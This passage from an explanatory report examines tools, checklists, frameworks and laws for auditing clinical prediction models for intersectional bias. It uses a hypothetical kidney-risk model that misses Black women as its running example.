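Souligne and Subbian are more convincing when they argue that existing code doesn't fit clinical work. Fairlearn's ordinary measures compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so they give false results when treatment prevents the outcome, as it did at the kidney hospital. Wastvedt and colleagues had already published a correction for this, but in R, a language used mainly by statisticians. Souligne and Subbian say that fitting that code into an ordinary machine-learning project took substantial work. FairLogue's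 Python translation provides a practical tool that was missing.

They also describe the toolkit as open to users of all skill levels and say that it requires "minimal expertise", but their own warnings suggest that it requires more. A user has to know when a low u-value is not evidence of fairness, and has to work out what it means when the toolkit's two ways of estimating error rates disagree.

Software also needs upkeep. FairLogue's developers wrote it for Python 3.10, which was due to stop receiving security fixes in October 2026, about six months after the FairLogue paper appeared. A hospital that adopted the toolkit would need someone to keep it running on newer versions of Python.

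Writing code is becoming less of an obstacle because AI agents now write programs far larger than an audit script. An agent could translate a statistical method from R to Python, but it couldn't fill in a patient's race when the record leaves it blank. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk (2024) point out in *Revisiting Technical Bias Mitigation Strategies* that data on protected attributes are often missing or restricted by law, and that most health insurers don't collect them. Most staff who answered the survey after Lu and colleagues' audit at Stanford named the same obstacle. The audit had taken about three weeks of one person's time in each setting.

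Someone also has to decide what the hospital is trying to equalize, and Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk find that developers usually do so by default. Patients may prefer a model that ignores race and gender, while clinicians may consider both medically relevant. The choice of characteristic also matters because, in one study they cite, improving fairness for one reduced it for others by as much as 88.3%. They recommend that developers negotiate these choices with patients and clinicians, but acknowledge that their proposed method for doing so remains theoretical.

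Finally, an audit has to lead to a decision. FairLogue measures disparities but does not correct them. Its published tests used research data, so they don't show whether a hospital would change a model, or anything else, in response to its results. If the kidney hospital's analyst found that the model missed half of the Black women whose kidneys failed, the finding would help patients only if a manager were required to respond to it.

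### Checklists for what software leaves out

The Fairlearn tutorial covers much more than software. Wang, Maslej and Sikstrom describe a 2004 study in which clinicians assessed Black and white patients from written transcripts with every clue to race removed. The clinicians still rated the Black men as more psychotic. The men may have struggled to get care and been more ill by the time anyone assessed them, or poor treatment in the past may have made them tense or distrustful. Wang and colleagues suggest more structured assessments, which have reduced but not eliminated diagnostic bias in some research. They also question whether correcting the model would improve Black men's access to treatment. Software can draw attention to the problem, but to fix it clinicians would have to change how they assess patients.

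Several groups have written checklists for the parts of the theory that a program can't carry out. The Public Health Agency of Canada published one, called SIITHIA, in *How to integrate Intersectionality Theory in Quantitative Health Equity Analysis?* (Blair, El-Samra and colleagues, 2022). It has 36 items drawn from 34 studies of health inequality. The report states that comparing subgroups or testing for interactions is not enough to apply the theory.

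Under SIITHIA's statistical items, researchers should report both absolute and relative inequalities, distinguish additive from multiplicative interaction, and justify their choice of reference group. Three items call for involving the people affected when setting the research questions, designing the methods and interpreting the findings. Two others call for data on causes that somebody could change. At the kidney hospital, an analyst following those two items would record clinic opening hours as well as race and sex.

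Blair and colleagues call the checklist a prototype because only ten experts reviewed it. They wrote it for people trained in epidemiology who compare groups in a population, so someone auditing a clinical model would have to adapt it. For example, it doesn't cover how to choose a cutoff for flagging patients or how treatment distorts a model's measured errors.

Another tool covers the stage when a hospital starts using a new practice. Researchers often plan that stage with the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR), a list of factors that help or hinder a new practice. In *Developing the intersectionality supplemented Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) and tools*, Rodrigues, Fahim and colleagues (2023) added two factors: the wider society's culture, and its overlapping systems of privilege and oppression. They also wrote questions for 13 of the resulting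 28 factors, asking who holds power in the organization, what staff assume about patients in insecure housing, and whether part-time employees get paid time to reflect on the change.

A hospital could use these questions to find out why flagged Black women weren't reaching the kidney clinic. The questions would be less help with the model itself, because Rodrigues and colleagues wrote none for CFIR's section on the characteristics of the new practice, which they judged irrelevant to the stage they were studying. For a clinical model, that section would cover what the model predicts and how well it works for each group. Experts developed the questions by consensus, and most of them identified as white, heterosexual and female and had high incomes. The study did not test the questions in a hospital.

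### What AI experts say they need

Vethman and colleagues asked AI experts directly. They first gathered 268 papers that mentioned intersectionality from two conferences on the ethics of AI. They kept the 63 that appeared to use the theory in its broader sense, with attention to power, social context or social justice. From these they extracted 206 recommendations and sorted them into five themes:

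- work with people from other disciplines before settling technical details
- write down the team's own social position and the perspectives it lacks
- give affected communities a share in running the project, and pay them for their time
- examine who benefits from the system, who could be harmed and who has a say
- ask whether the data and measures serve social justice, and whether AI suits the problem at all.

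Many of the recommendations are specific enough to follow. One is to let people harmed by a system complain anonymously and as a group, because some may be ashamed or afraid to complain alone. Another is for teams to record the objections of members they outvote. One paper describes how technology workers can organize strikes.

The researchers then discussed draft recommendations with 27 people at a Dutch research institute, including data scientists, project managers and a human rights lawyer. Many feared they did not know enough. They wanted to apply intersectionality "perfectly", worried about their blind spots, and were used to knowing all the steps in advance, ideally from a checklist. One asked, "There can be so many intersections. How do you check all of them?"

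Software can calculate results for every combination of the recorded attributes, and Cherian and Candès's method gives margins of error that hold for many groups at once. People still have to judge which attributes to record and what to do about groups too small to measure. Vethman and colleagues argue that AI experts should accept some discomfort and start small, for instance by inviting a colleague from another department or contacting a few organizations that represent affected people.

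The participants also doubted that their employers would let them follow the advice. One said most projects in their career had tried to do as much as possible with the available data, without asking whether the analysis would give a meaningful answer. Others said that clients valued numbers over interviews, and that funding sometimes required an AI solution regardless of the problem. Some thought written recommendations would help them argue with managers and funders.

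The participants came from a single institute and had chosen to attend a workshop on intersectionality, so less interested colleagues would probably be harder to persuade. The researchers have not yet checked their recommendations with activists or people harmed by AI systems.

A checklist can reassure people like these and make sure a question comes up in a meeting, but it can't guarantee a good answer. A team asked to state its social position could write two sentences and change nothing about the model. Someone who understands the setting has to read the answers and be able to require more work from the team.

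### How much guidance already exists

Health researchers have plenty of guidance to choose from. *Frameworks encompassing intersectional perspective of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amaya Santos, Vargas and Bermúdez-Tamayo, 2026) reviews 43 frameworks published between 2014 and 2024 for how they deal with intersectional bias.

| Characteristic | Frameworks addressing it, out of 43 |
|---|---|
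| Gender or sex | 22 (51.2%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 19 (44.2%) |
| Disability | 6 (14%) |
| Citizenship | 4 (9.3%) |

At most 19 of the 43 frameworks could have addressed race and sex together, so most offer no specific help with auditing for bias against Black women. Amaya Santos and colleagues nevertheless rated 21 frameworks as highly inclusive. At least 15 of those did not address disability, since only six of the 43 did. The review also counted 21 bias-reduction strategies in the frameworks, which suggests that people writing new guidance should concentrate on the neglected groups.

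*PREFER-IT* (Pita Ferreira, Soriano Longarón and colleagues, 2026) offers one of the newest frameworks. It came out of a five-day workshop in the Netherlands with 37 experts, three of whom took part as patients. It sorts its advice into eight themes, such as representative data, digital literacy and legal accountability, and assigns them to stages from design to monitoring. It notes that earlier work paid more attention to collecting data and designing models than to what happens once a model is in use. The kidney hospital lost many of its flagged Black women at that later stage.

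Frameworks offer guidance, but there is less evidence about what people do in practice. Dinh and colleagues designed their review to find out how researchers have applied intersectionality in health AI and how much those researchers involved patients. Their search in January 2026 returned 4,191 records, including duplicates. They aimed to submit the results by the end of October. Two transplant patients are helping to run the review.

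The review will probably miss some of the relevant software. The team searched medical, nursing and psychology databases but none devoted to computer science, and removed conference material from two of them, although machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences. The review also excludes studies that have not passed peer review. It should give a good picture of what reaches medical journals, but a low count of practical methods there would not prove that the methods don't exist.

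### What standards and laws require

Journals and regulators could require researchers and developers to use the tools, but most of their rules don't mention intersectional groups. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, asks researchers to report performance for important subgroups, with confidence intervals. A study can comply by giving one result for women and another for Black patients. STANDING Together, a 2024 set of recommendations on health datasets, asks developers to identify in advance the groups at risk of harm in their setting and to check performance for them. The kidney hospital could name Black women over 65 as such a group, but its staff would decide whether to do so.

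American civil rights law has come closer to Crenshaw's argument. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule prohibiting health programs that receive federal money from discriminating on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age, disability or any combination of these. The judge in the General Motors case had refused to consider such a combination in 1976. The rule also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify clinical tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them, but it did not require an intersectional audit. Patients may also find it difficult to win a lawsuit. Legal scholars cited by Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk say that a biased algorithm is not enough without an actual injury.

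The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, sets rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and the data must adequately represent the people the system will be used on. The act doesn't explicitly require developers to check combinations of attributes, but it allows them, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. This could remove one obstacle to an audit.

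In July 2025, the US executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* named intersectionality among the concepts that it associates with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" and is meant to keep out of AI. The order applies to large language models that federal agencies buy, so it doesn't cover tools such as kidney risk scores, and it doesn't ban audits. But a company that sells language models to federal agencies may now hesitate to describe its testing as intersectional, even if it still runs the same tests.

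Earlier in 2025, before that order, the US National Institutes of Health cancelled hundreds of grants, many of them for research on health inequality. Researchers and states challenged the cancellations in court. It is unclear how much work on intersectional audits was lost. FairLogue's clinical tests all relied on All of Us, a research program that the agency runs.
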